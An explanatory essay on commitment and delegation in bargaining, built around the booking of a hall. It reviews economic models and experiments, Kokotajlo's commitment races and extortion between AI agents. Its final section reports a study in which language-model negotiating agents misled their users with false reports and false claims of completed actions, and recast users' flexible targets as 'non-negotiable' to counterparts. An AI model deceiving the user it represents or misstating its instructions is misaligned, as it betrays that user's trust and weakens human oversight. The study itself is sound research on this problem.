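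Having another hall available protects the agent better. If the company could get 45 elsewhere, an owner who left it only 10 would lose the booking, even if the owner knew the agent was flexible. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) explain that, in theory, such an outside option also removes the reason to pretend to be stubborn, so two flexible bargainers should agree immediately. In their experiment, people with outside options imitated stubborn types less and agreed sooner, but only when they shared an idea of what counted as a stubborn demand. They also took their outside options too often, and the total gains were no higher than without them. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a concern for fairness.

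Some evidence suggests that people see the value of seeming stubborn. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested the Abreu and Gul model in the laboratory. When they introduced stubborn types, other players copied those types' demands, as the theory predicts.

### People who chose how firmly to bind themselves

If a higher cost of backing down brings a better deal, people who can set that cost should set it high. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, tested this with a modified ultimatum game. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder announced a minimum acceptable share and set the cost they would pay if they accepted less. The proposer saw both figures.

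This cost is a lump sum, unlike the costs in Muthoo's and Dutta's models, so its effect is easy to calculate. If a responder announces a minimum of 60 out of 100 and sets the cost of accepting less at 20, accepting an offer of 25 would leave the responder with 5, while refusing would leave nothing. A proposer who understands this and expects the responder to care only about money needs to offer only a little over 20, as if the responder had asked for 20. The demand for 60 is fully credible only if the cost is at least 60.

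Fewer than 40% of responders set a cost high enough to make their commitment fully credible. The rest committed only partially, even though they would have paid the cost only if they backed down. Their caution does not seem to have helped them, since proposers were more likely to give way, and offered more, when the commitment was fully credible. But responders chose their own costs, so those who committed fully may also have made different demands. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than if the experimenters had assigned the costs.

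A responder might commit only partially to leave room for a deal. If the proposer also has a minimum, say 50, a responder firmly bound to 60 will end up with nothing, while one who can back down might still accept 50. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the proposer's minimum before they committed. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, the information did not change how responders committed, so fear of a clash with the proposer's minimum was probably not the motive. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to leave themselves a way out.

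Perhaps many responders wanted to be able to accept a poor offer if one came. That would be much the same instinct as the developers' preference for reversible actions, and here it weakened the responders' position. Chlaß and Miettinen's responders, who could not back down, asked for about half and nearly always got it. Together, the two experiments suggest that people gain from a binding demand but often choose not to make their own demands binding.

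### Costs the other side must know about

Muthoo and Dutta both assume that each party knows the other's revoking cost before making its demand. If the owner is wrong about the company's cost, the result can be much worse than a poor price. Suppose both costs are 3 and the company demands 50, but the owner believes that the company can retreat for free and demands 90. Accepting the remaining 10 would cost the company 120, and backing down to 50 would cost the owner the same. Neither backs down, so the hall stays empty. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, the parties learn their own costs only after making their demands. Crawford used it to explain how an impasse can arise when both sides commit.

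The company can also be wrong about the owner. It might demand 50 and then learn that another customer has made an offer, so the owner will now leave it no more than 30. An agent that can retreat at no cost takes the 30. An agent with a marginal cost of 3 would lose 60 by retreating from 50 to 30, so it gives up a deal that would have benefited both sides. The high revoking cost, which seemed to have no downside when all the figures were known, has removed the company's option value.

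Backing out must also bring a real loss. In Dutta's examples, a union leader may lose a job and a president may lose an election. A software agent has neither to lose, so the loss has to fall on its principal. For example, the company could forfeit a deposit, or owners could stop believing its agents. Losing an owner's trust does the company almost no harm if it will never deal with that owner again. Writing a fee for backing out into the contract is one way to create a loss that the owner can check.

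The last important assumption is that the parties get a single attempt. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, calls this feature of his earlier model unrealistic and lets the parties make new demands whenever both have stuck to their old ones. If both stick, they now get another round instead of nothing, so even a party that can back down freely has a reason to hold out. But the owner also has more reason to hold out. If both are equally patient and expect the next round to end in the same division, the two effects cancel and the limits on the company's share stay as calculated above, but a company less patient than the owner does worse.

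In this version, a party still benefits from having higher revoking costs. Agreement is immediate if the parties always abandon a plan when both prefer another. Dutta considers this assumption suitable for bargainers who know each other well. Without it, some equilibria begin with extreme demands that soften each round, and the delay hurts both sides. Muthoo's result also depends on patience. Dutta reports that when Leventoglu and Tarar (2005) replaced the Nash solution with an explicit exchange of offers, the parties divided the gains without waste only in the limit as they became perfectly patient.

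## When both sides commit

If the party that finds it harder to back down gets better terms, both sides have a reason to bind themselves. They may then bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met. Suppose the company and the owner of the hall again have €100 to divide. If the company cannot accept less than €70 and the owner cannot accept less than €60, the hall stays empty, although any price between €500 and €600 would have left both better off. Sensible bargainers should foresee this risk, so economists have tried to explain why they might take it anyway.

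### Uncertainty about who can back down

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, traced such failures to costs of backing down that the parties learn only after making their demands. If the demands clash, each side learns its own cost but not the other's, then holds firm or backs down. The general problem was intractable, so Crawford focused on a case in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole deal is worth. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, reworks this case with the stick-or-accept choice from his model with known costs.

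Let each side have a 40% chance of a prohibitive cost, independently of the other. An equal split looks safe, but it does not last. If the owner asks for 50, the company can ask for 75 and expect 52.5 on average, because the owner will often be free to give way. The owner can reason in the same way. In one equilibrium, both ask for 70, with these results:

| Who cannot back down | Probability | Company gets | Owner gets |
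|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | 50 | 50 |
| Only the company | 24% | 70 | 30 |
| Only the owner | 24% | 30 | 70 |
| Both | 16% | 0 | 0 |

Each side expects 42, and the remaining 16 is lost to impasses. The company cannot do better by asking for less while the owner still asks for 70. If it asks for 50, the demands still clash and it expects about 34. If it asks for 30, it avoids a clash but gets only 30. Asking for more than 70 is worse still, because it leaves the owner so little that the owner will hold firm even when free to back down.

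Dutta proves that when commitments are unreliable, with a chance below one half that backing down carries a prohibitive cost, every equilibrium in the model has some risk of an impasse. When that chance is high, there are usually safe equilibria as well, because a party that demanded more would too often face an opponent who cannot back down.

Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion. In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), binding oneself costs little and cannot be undone. Either one side takes everything or, in the only equilibrium that treats both sides alike, the talks probably fail. Their 2008 article adds the possibility that an attempt to commit fails, which leaves that party free to take whatever it can get. With this possibility, both sides try to claim the full €100.

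Suppose that attempts to commit succeed 40% of the time and that two uncommitted parties split the money equally. If the owner succeeds in claiming 100, the company gets nothing, whether or not it tries to commit. If the owner fails, the company gets 100 by succeeding and 50 otherwise. Trying to commit adds 12 to the company's average result, far more than the small cost of the attempt. Modest commitments do not solve the problem. If the owner commits to claiming 50, the company can take the other 50 without paying to bind itself, but an owner who expects the company to stay uncommitted will claim more than 50.

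With a success rate of 40%, the talks fail 16% of the time and each side again expects 42, before subtracting the cost of trying. With a success rate of 90%, they fail 81% of the time and each side expects only 9.5. So in this model, unlike Crawford's, more reliable commitments leave both sides worse off.

Dutta objects that the 2008 model relies too heavily on chance. When an attempt to commit fails, the party has to give way regardless of what the other side does. A real bargainer who could back down without penalty might still hold firm, hoping the other side would yield first.

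The impasse arises in both models because the parties choose their demands before they know who will be able to back down. Each is tempted to ask for too much because the other might give way, and sometimes neither can retreat. If the costs of backing down are known in advance, as in Muthoo's model, this temptation disappears. A company that knows the owner will hold firm at 60 asks for 40, because a higher demand would bring it nothing.

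Uncertainty alone does not always cause an impasse, however. In another version of Dutta's model, both sides face the same revoking cost, which can take any value in a range, and they learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Suppose the company demands 80 and the owner 60. Backing down would give the company 40 minus the cost, and the owner 20 minus the cost. If the cost is 30, the company backs down and the owner does not, so the side that demanded more gives way. Dutta shows that bargainers who anticipate this make compatible demands. The result also holds when the two sides' costs are independent, if high costs are sufficiently likely. All-or-nothing costs weaken the incentive to moderate demands, and a hard limit written into a software agent may act as such a cost.

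An impasse is harder to avoid with more parties. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups in which each member can declare the least they will accept, though the declaration may not bind them. If everyone must agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. An agent scheduling a meeting for eight people faces the harder case, where everyone must agree, unless the meeting can go ahead without some of them.

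### When both would rather be unable to commit

Two commitments can leave both sides worse off even without an impasse. Leventoglu and Tarar (2005) studied negotiators who make public demands and lose support at home if they accept less. When both would lose similar amounts of support, making a public demand is each negotiator's best choice whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither could make one.

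In a hypothetical example, each side can stay silent or announce publicly that it will take no less than 70. A side that announces loses 50 cents for every euro it then retreats. If only one side announces, it gets 70. If both do, they settle for 50 each, and each loses 10 for retreating by 20. The company's result comes first in each cell.

| | Owner stays silent | Owner announces 70 |
|---|---|---|
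| Company stays silent | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
| Company announces 70 | 70 and 30 | 40 and 40 |

The company gets more by making an announcement whatever the owner does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if the owner stays silent, and 40 instead of 30 if the owner announces 70. The owner is in the same position, so both make announcements and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by staying silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sensible choices produce a result that neither side wants.

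If retreating costs more, say €1.50 for each euro conceded, two announcements leave each side with 20. A company that knows the owner has already announced 70 should therefore stay silent and take 30. The game is now chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants to announce first, and the worst result comes when both announce without knowing that the other has.

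Leventoǧlu and Tarar saw their result as a reason to negotiate in secret, where neither side can stake its standing on a public demand. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) applies the idea to states in a crisis. If both sides use public commitments for leverage, war becomes an equilibrium outcome even when neither has private information.

### Commitment races and extortion

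Software may be able to bind itself faster and more firmly than a politician can. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could therefore rush into commitments before thinking them through. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to any credible threat if resisting would be worse, and it makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. The order depends less on clock time than on which agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own.

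Each of these agents would benefit from learning more before it commits, but also gains by committing before the others. Kokotajlo describes two systems that each resolve early to punish bullying. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses a different standard of fairness, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the two systems meet, their commitments lock them into a war.

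This could happen on a small scale with the hall. Suppose a spending rule stops the company from paying more than €550. The owner can then gain at most €50, while the company could still gain €100. The Nash solution remains €50 each, at a price of €550. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the company twice as much as the owner, at a price of about €533. If the owner's agent is bound to the Nash solution and the company's agent to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, there is no deal, even though each agent asks only for what it considers fair.

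Kokotajlo's case rests on argument, and he calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held". He considers the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, and replies that software could adopt a lifelong commitment through a change to its code, could prove more easily that it had done so, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These conditions may never all hold, and they fit a purchasing agent with a limited budget much less well than the powerful systems he is worried about. His argument also depends on agents giving in to whatever commitment they discover. If agents refused to reward early commitments, there would be much less reason to race.

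The same ability makes extortion possible. The day before the event, the owner's agent could threaten to cancel unless the company pays another €300. Cancelling would cost the owner the €550 fee and the company €2,000. Leaving the law aside, the company can ignore the threat if the owner is free to reconsider, because carrying it out would hurt the owner too. But if the agent has irrevocably bound itself to cancel unless it is paid, paying is cheaper for the company. Unlike a firm price set before the booking, the threat leaves the company worse off than if it had never met the owner.

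The company could protect itself by visibly binding itself never to pay, which requires the same ability the extortionist uses. If each side commits before seeing the other's commitment, the event is cancelled. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that being unable to commit credibly can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, but they also list extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks. The research they suggest includes ways to limit the power to commit and to keep humans involved.

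### Ways to avoid a collision

One remedy is to make a commitment conditional on what the other side has done. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, describes agents that each commit to a program that can use information about the other's program. In its simplified example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

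Two agents with this rule agree on an equal split, because each can see that the other will never accept less than half. But an agent with this rule still reaches no deal with one that is bound to demand €60, so the rule does not settle disagreements about what is fair. An agent with this rule also takes the whole €100 when it meets a reversible agent that always gives way in the end.

A conditional commitment can also include an escape clause that replaces two clashing demands with an equal split. In the announcement game, if both sides made announcements, each would then get 50 instead of 40. The clause should apply only if the other side has it too. Otherwise, an owner could bind itself unconditionally to 70, and the company's clause would release the company from its own demand. Each agent therefore has to check the other's program or have a third party they both trust check it. The essay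 doesn't address this difficulty because it assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information.

A reader commenting on the essay proposes penalties that grow with the size of the clash. If both sides demand 51, each destroys some of the other's share, and under the suggested formula both end up with 47, which is much better than nothing. But if the penalties are too mild, a party could demand 70 in the hope that the other side will give in, and lose nothing if it doesn't. When both sides demand the same amount D above 50, the formula leaves each with 200 − 3D, so each gets 20 if both demand 60, and nothing if both demand two thirds of the total. Graded penalties therefore help with small disagreements but offer little protection from large ones.

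In the essay, agents can also commit in stages. The company could first bind itself to pay no more than €560, and the owner to accept no less than €530, leaving the exact price for later. These limits are compatible and leave only €30 to negotiate. But if the parties can't agree on how to divide that €30, they still lose the whole €100, so the second stage needs as much care as the first. If the early limits are incompatible, committing in stages only makes the conflict happen sooner.

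Commitments can also expire. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), the parties take turns making offers, and before each offer both can bind themselves to a minimum for that round only. They reach a deal immediately. As in the theory that Chlaß and Miettinen tested, the side making the offer does best not to commit, so the other side asks for everything above what the proposer could get by refusing. The flexible proposer gets no more than its fallback if there is only one round, but it gets about 47 out of 100 if there are very many rounds, committing costs almost nothing and each delay reduces the value by 10%.

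Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, find that when commitments lapse at random, the parties begin with incompatible offers and agree once one side's commitment has lapsed. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. An expiry date turns a permanent impasse into a delay without requiring either agent to read the other's program, though it is less useful when there is little time left to agree.

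The simplest precaution is to check what the counterpart has committed to before making one's own commitment. An agent that checks accurately can always avoid a collision, but it lets the other side go first. In the chicken version of the announcement game, it sees that the owner has announced 70 and takes 30. If both agents insist on checking first, neither commits, and they can split the money equally once they stop waiting.

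The company's agent could instead ignore all messages until it is ready to make its own commitment. According to the essay, an owner has less reason to commit to a high demand if the company's agent will not learn of it in time to react. The essay describes this strategy as risky because the owner's agent may also be ignoring messages until it commits.

### What a reversible agent gains by giving way

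A reversible agent needs none of these devices to avoid a collision, because it can give way when the owner does not. Suppose the owner tries to bind itself to 70 and succeeds nine times in ten. The agent takes 30 when the attempt succeeds and 50 when it fails, so it expects 32. If the agent also tried to bind itself to 70, with the same success rate, it would expect only 9.5, because both attempts would succeed 81% of the time and the talks would then fail. Flexibility is therefore worth 22.5 to the company in this example.

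That advantage depends on the owner asking for only 70. If the owner knows that the agent will always give way, it can claim 100, or just below if the agent needs a small gain to agree. The reversible agent then expects about 5 and the owner about 95, whereas two agents fighting over the full 100 would expect 9.5 each. Flexibility saves the €81 that the fight would have wasted, but the owner gets all of it, plus a little of what the company would have expected from the fight.

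An agent can make its concessions less predictable. If the owner demands 80, the company's agent could accept the remaining 20 with a probability slightly below five eighths and otherwise walk away. The owner would then get slightly less on average than the 50 from an equal split. If the owner asked for 95, the agent would accept slightly less than 53% of the time. An owner who knew this would have no reason to ask for more than half, but if the owner were already bound to a high demand, the two sides would still reach a deal some of the time.

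This works only if the refusals are final, and an agent that can reverse its decisions can always come back the next day. Even an agent that gives way most of the time therefore needs to be able to make an irreversible decision to protect itself from exploitation.

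## When the principal can overrule the agent

An agent's decision is not final if its principal can reverse it. If the company's agent turns down a price of €580 for the hall and breaks off the talks, but the owner can then phone the manager and get the manager to accept, the agent's refusal has committed nobody. A principal can also benefit from dividing the roles. A manager who would concede in person can send an agent who has no power to concede, and then stay out of reach.

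### Sending an agent as a commitment

Schelling described two ways a bargaining agent can bind a principal. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or it can choose an agent whose interests differ from its own. His example of the second was car insurance. A driver might prefer a poor settlement to a lawsuit, but the insurer has to protect its reputation in later claims, so its threat to go to court is easier to believe. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a theoretical paper on commitment devices, likewise treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the principal to whatever they require.

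In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed, for competing firms, that a principal can get this effect from the agent's pay alone. The earlier duopoly can illustrate this if each unit now costs 30 to make and the price is 150 minus the combined output. Profits at every output are unchanged, so two firms that choose at the same time still each make 40 units and earn 1,600.

Suppose the first firm's owner now hires a manager and pays her according to sales revenue instead of profit. She ignores the cost of production, so her best output is 75 − q₂/2, where a manager paid for profit would choose 60 − q₂/2. The rival's manager knows how she is paid and replies with 60 − q₁/2. The resulting outputs are 60 and 30, and the firms earn 1,800 and 900. The first firm got the same results earlier by signing delivery contracts before its rival could act. This time neither firm moves first, and the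 manager remains free to cut her output but has no wish to.

The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best pay scheme given the other's, both put a weight of 20% on profit and 80% on revenue. Each firm then makes 48 units and earns 1,152, which is 448 less than if both had paid their managers on profit alone. When firms compete on price, profits rise instead, because each owner gains by hiring a less aggressive manager.

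In the laboratory experiments in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners could pay managers for profit alone or add a sales bonus. They rarely chose the bonus, although in theory it should have raised their profits. They had good reason, because managers with different contracts did not adjust to each other as the theory assumes. In the example above, if the rival's manager keeps making 40 units, the manager paid for revenue makes 55 and her owner's profit falls to 1,375.

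### A minimum price for the seller's agent

In bargaining, the simplest such contract is a minimum price. Cai and Cont (2004), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, study a seller who does not know what each customer would pay and hires an agent who will find out. The agent earns a commission only on the part of the price above a minimum, z, and would owe the seller money for a sale below it. If the customer would pay at most s, and the agent normally wins a share r of whatever there is to divide, the price is

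z + r × (s − z).

If s is below z, there is no sale.

Suppose the owner of the hall would accept €500 and hires such an agent, and that the agent and a customer always settle halfway between the lowest price the agent can accept and the most the customer would pay. A customer who would pay up to €600 then pays €550. If the agent has a minimum of €560, the same customer pays €580. But a customer who would pay at most €550 now goes away, although any price between €500 and €550 would have suited both the customer and the owner.

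The owner has to weigh higher prices against lost bookings. If customers' limits are spread evenly between €500 and €600, the best minimum is about €533. It raises the owner's average gain per customer, before paying the agent, from €25 to €33, but one customer in three leaves without booking and 11% of the total gains from trade disappear. The best fixed price, €550, would bring the owner an average gain of only €25, because the agent could no longer charge more to customers who will pay more.

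Cai and Cont find larger effects in a numerical example in their 2001 working paper, where the agent's effort also matters. Using the contract strategically raises the seller's payoff by more than 65%, but 39% of negotiations fail, and these failures waste about 16% of the total gains.

They suggest that American car dealers use such a minimum. Salespeople typically earn 25–30% of the gross profit on a car, measured from the invoice price. The dealer's true cost is lower, because manufacturers later refund part of the invoice, usually 2–3%, and pay other incentives. On a car with an invoice of $30,000 and a refund of 3%, a sale at $29,500 would leave the dealer $400 ahead before operating costs. The salesperson would have no reason to agree to the sale, because it would earn them no commission.

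A high minimum also weakens the agent's motivation, since less of each sale earns commission. Cai and Cont therefore find that a seller should give a less able agent a higher minimum and weaker incentives, and allow a more able one more discretion. In the working paper, this result applies only when effort makes the agent a better bargainer. If effort instead brings in more customers, a higher optimal minimum can go with either stronger or weaker optimal incentives.

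A software agent needs no commission, so an owner could program the minimum directly and avoid this trade-off. Two of Cai and Cont's assumptions would still matter: that customers can see the contract and that the owner cannot renegotiate it.

### Instructions the counterpart cannot see

Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai proved in 1991 that, under ideal conditions, principals who all hire agents can reach any efficient outcome of the game they would otherwise have played themselves. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The proof assumes that everyone can see the contracts, that nobody can renegotiate them, and that the agents create no problems of their own for their principals.

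The manager's pay contract loses much of its power if the rival cannot see it. As with secret delivery contracts in the duopoly, the rival will not cut its output, because the first firm's owner would gain by secretly paying the manager for profit. Both firms therefore return to 40.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that hidden contracts have no commitment value if everyone knows that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract can solve the ordinary problems between them, such as how to make the agent work hard. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, a clause that the principal includes only to motivate the agent or to share risk may also bind the agent in its dealings with others.

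A commission can work this way. Suppose hall owners have to pay their agents 25% of everything above €500 to get them to do the job properly, and completing a booking takes €10 worth of an agent's time. The agent will refuse any price below €540, because the commission would be less than €10. A customer who would pay €600 can work this out without seeing the contract if they know how the trade pays its agents. Only the €60 between €540 and €600 is then open to negotiation, and an equal split gives a price of €570, instead of the €550 that would come from splitting the full €100 above €500.

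A software agent whose goals exactly match its principal's largely lacks this kind of protection. It loses nothing of its own by closing a deal, so it comes close to the case in which Katz found hidden instructions worthless. Its principal has to make the instructions visible for them to influence anyone.

An agent that merely announces limits on its authority may not be believed. In an experiment reported in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), one player could divide a sum of money personally or let a third person decide. A responder could veto the division but could not check who had made it. A significant number of proposers divided the money themselves but claimed that they had delegated the decision. The owner of a hall has the same reason to doubt an agent that blames a low offer on its manager.

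### Instructions the principal can rewrite

Even a visible minimum price is ineffective if the principal is willing to change it during the talks. Suppose the owner's agent shows a customer the €560 minimum. The customer would pay €600, but says that €550 is the limit and asks the agent to check with the owner. If the owner believes this, they would rather drop the minimum and get €525 than leave the hall empty. Customers who expect this will all claim that they can't pay the minimum.

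In a short review of later research, Cai and Cont conclude that secret or renegotiable contracts limit the commitment effect of delegation but do not eliminate it. When renegotiation is possible, the effect usually survives only if the agent knows something that the principal does not.

The owner can benefit from not knowing how much a customer would pay. Half the customers would pay €600 and half €550, and only the agent learns which kind it has met. Before each negotiation, the agent has one chance to ask the owner to drop the €560 minimum. The agent earns commission on everything above the minimum, so it always asks, whichever kind of customer it has, and the owner learns nothing from the request. Refusing brings in €80 above the owner's €500 from the €600 customers and nothing from the others, an average of €40. Agreeing brings in €50 from the €600 customers and €25 from the others, an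 average of €37.50, so the owner refuses and keeps the minimum.

An owner who followed the conversation live would know when a booking was about to fail and would step in to save it. The richer customers would then hold out until the owner stepped in for them too, and the average would fall to €37.50. Software makes such supervision easy, since an agent can report every message as it arrives. Supervision has other benefits, but here it weakens the owner's bargaining position.

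A principal can also refuse to renegotiate to protect its reputation. Cai and Cont suggest that this works best for a seller with many customers or several agents, because a concession to one would encourage the rest to ask for the same. They also describe a model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard in which two competing firms both use agents. Public contracts still have some effect in that model even though the parties can rewrite them, because when the agent has private information, the existing terms restrict what the principal and the agent can agree on afterwards.

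A principal's power to take over the talks completely can also let the opponent offer less. In Kosterina's *Delegated Bargaining* (2020), an opponent makes all the offers, and the principal decides before each one whether to receive it personally or leave it to an agent. The agent knows what the deal would cost to carry out, but the principal does not. If the principal had to leave every round to the agent, the opponent would start by offering enough to satisfy an agent facing the highest cost, or the whole benefit of the deal if the cost might exceed it. But the opponent never needs to offer that much, because the principal will eventually step in if the agent keeps refusing, and always makes a deal immediately after stepping in.

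Kosterina proves that the principal's best possible result is strictly worse than if she could commit to delegating for good. Some equilibria still end in immediate agreement. In the others, the parties take longer to agree, and any benefit from using the agent comes at the beginning, so a principal whose agent has negotiated for a long time without success is gaining nothing from the agent. The opponent also does better in these delayed equilibria when the agent's interests are closer to the principal's. As in Katz's analysis, an agent that fully shares its principal's aims may be a weaker bargainer.

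### What a right of approval does to the price

Requiring approval for a deal can bring the price down if the people who have to approve it would really reject a higher price. An agent who says "My principal will not approve more than €540" is then describing which deals are possible.

Suppose a committee of five has to approve the hall, and its members would pay at most €600, €580, €560, €540 and €520. If three votes are enough, the committee will approve any price up to €560. The owner would accept €500, so he and the agent split the difference at €530. If the company's rules require four votes, the highest acceptable price is €540 and the split comes to €520. The stricter rule saves the company €10 without changing the most any member is willing to pay.

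Requiring more than a simple majority for ratification also makes failure more likely. If another customer offers the owner €550, the company has to pay more. Three members would gladly pay €555, but four votes are required, so the company loses the hall. Haller and Holden, whose work Cai and Cont summarize, reached both conclusions. A group whose members disagree may want the stricter requirement to bargain better, but may then miss deals that its median member would have liked.

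Approval has the opposite effect on the price when the manager would accept the agent's deal but can use the right of approval to ask for more. The agent is then telling the owner that no deal it accepts is final.

Suppose the owner would accept €550 if the agent could sign. But the agent needs a manager's approval, and the owner knows from experience that half of managers approve at once and half demand another €20 off. The owner would grant the discount rather than look for a new customer, so agreeing to €550 with the agent would bring in an average of only €540. The owner therefore holds out for €560, which averages €550 after the discounts.

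Managers who always ask for the discount pay €540, while those who never ask pay €560, which is €10 more than if their agents had been able to sign. Some deals also fail. For example, a manager who never asks and could get an equally good hall for €555 turns down €560, but would have approved €550.

The company can keep the advantage of the committee rule and remove the owner's reason to hold back by limiting the committee to accepting or refusing the agent's deal once, with a refusal ending the talks. The owner would have to be able to verify that rule, and the company could no longer rescue a deal by offering a little more.

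Counterparts may also hold back offers when an agent must justify its decisions afterwards. *Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2002) considers a seller's representative who would struggle to explain to his principal why he had accepted less than an offer he had already refused, so every refusal raises the least he can take. The buyer makes all the offers until the last round, when a fair lottery decides who makes the final one.

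Suppose they have €100 to divide. If the representative has refused nothing, he can expect €50 from the last round: everything if he makes the final offer and nothing if the buyer does. If he has refused an offer of €40, the buyer's final offer must be at least €40, so he can expect

½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70.

An early offer of €40 will fail and cost the buyer €20 later. If waiting costs nothing, the representative will accept an early offer of x only if x is at least 50 + x/2, which means he will accept nothing below €100. So even when waiting has a small cost, the buyer makes no serious offer until the deadline. Both sides lose from the delay, and the seller gains nothing from the representative's inability to retreat.

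Fershtman and Seidmann found this in 1993 for representatives who can never accept less than they have refused. Calabuig and colleagues let the representative give up a fraction ε of the refused offer, at a cost of λ for each euro conceded. Refusals then have an effect only if ε is less than 1/(1 + λ). If each euro conceded costs him another 50 cents (λ = 0.5), refusals have no effect once he can give up two thirds or more of the refused offer.

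With a second buyer, the same rule can help the seller. The buyer who values the good less would get nothing in the last round and so has reason to make serious offers early. If that buyer's valuation is high enough, the other has to compete, and the seller gets an immediate deal at a higher price than from one buyer alone. A representative who is too rigid can lose this advantage by demanding more than the lower-valuation buyer can pay.

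### People bargaining through others

People who bargain face to face in laboratories usually reach efficient deals, but negotiations elsewhere often fail. In *Bargaining Through Agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) suspected that this was because parties outside the laboratory often send representatives. They had agents bargain in place of principals and found that inefficiency increased substantially. This fits the prediction that tougher agents will sometimes miss good deals, but we cannot tell from the loss of efficiency alone whether the principals gained from their agents' toughness.

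Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation in the ultimatum game. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. This advantage cannot come from commitment, because the proposer's offer is final even without a delegate. It may arise because a third person makes the game feel more competitive and less like a question of fairness between two people.

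Responders received smaller shares when they used delegates and the proposer could not observe this. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to a belief that delegates are more willing to accept tough offers. A company that lets software accept offers may face the same problem. If counterparts assume that an agent will take any offer better than nothing, they may make worse offers than they would to a person, even when they are not sure which they are facing.

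*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on people who use AI agents they cannot overrule. In the study, 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. A language model could suggest moves in one game, comment on the player's plans in another, and act for the player, who had no veto, in a third. Players decided each turn whether to use it.

Only the games with the autonomous agent seemed to produce larger gains than games among people without AI. The human groups had achieved 54% of the possible gains, and the estimated improvement was 8 percentage points, which was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.034) but not after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Players preferred the version that only made suggestions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent's proposals, which often benefited several players, so the experiment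 provides little evidence about commitment. It does suggest that the ability to overrule an agent can reduce gains even when nobody is trying to exploit that ability, because people may replace good decisions with worse ones.

### Language-model agents that consult their users

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with software. Its framework, PRESENT, compares the same negotiation with and without a participating user. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games, including selling a car, agreeing on a service contract and dividing camping supplies. Eight language models played the agents, with the same model on both sides of each negotiation.

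In the setting without users, each agent received a description of its principal's preferences and could close a deal alone. In the other setting, one side had a user, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, who knew the preferences and gave the agent instructions at the start. The agent could ask the user for advice during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to close a deal. If the user refused, the negotiation continued. Pan and colleagues also tested users who gave advice only at the start, and passive users who answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you".

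| User's part in the talks | Change in payout | Agents that misled their user | Agents that misled the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Advice at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

"Misled" here covers false reports, false claims to have done something, invented urgency, and promises to the counterpart about matters outside the deal. Many of these may have been mistakes. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the cases and agreed fairly well with a human reader on a sample of 20 negotiations.

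An active user brought higher payouts in five of the seven games. The gain was largest when players argued only over a price or a sum of money, reaching 36% in a simple sale and 26% in an ultimatum game with repeated offers. There was no clear gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods and could both benefit from a good trade. The average gain was 19% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a statistically insignificant 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

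Agents with active users bargained harder. On average, they opened with more aggressive offers, made smaller concessions, and made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9. More of them also used a version of Schelling's tactic: 17.4% presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed limit, compared with 2.9%. In one case, a user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the counterpart that it was "non-negotiable".

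Using this tactic had little connection with the payout. Within each model, the typical correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.39 for an aggressive opening offer. One reason, according to the theory, is that an agent that loses nothing by dropping a "non-negotiable" figure has not committed anyone to it. Whether such agents later keep their promises is a separate question.

Misleading conduct also had a correlation close to zero with payouts, and it appeared even when the user was passive and payouts did not rise. Longer talks explained about a third of the increase in misleading statements to counterparts. The rate of misleading conduct varied greatly between models. Half of the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents misled their active users at least once, compared with 1.6% of the GPT-5.6 Terra agents.

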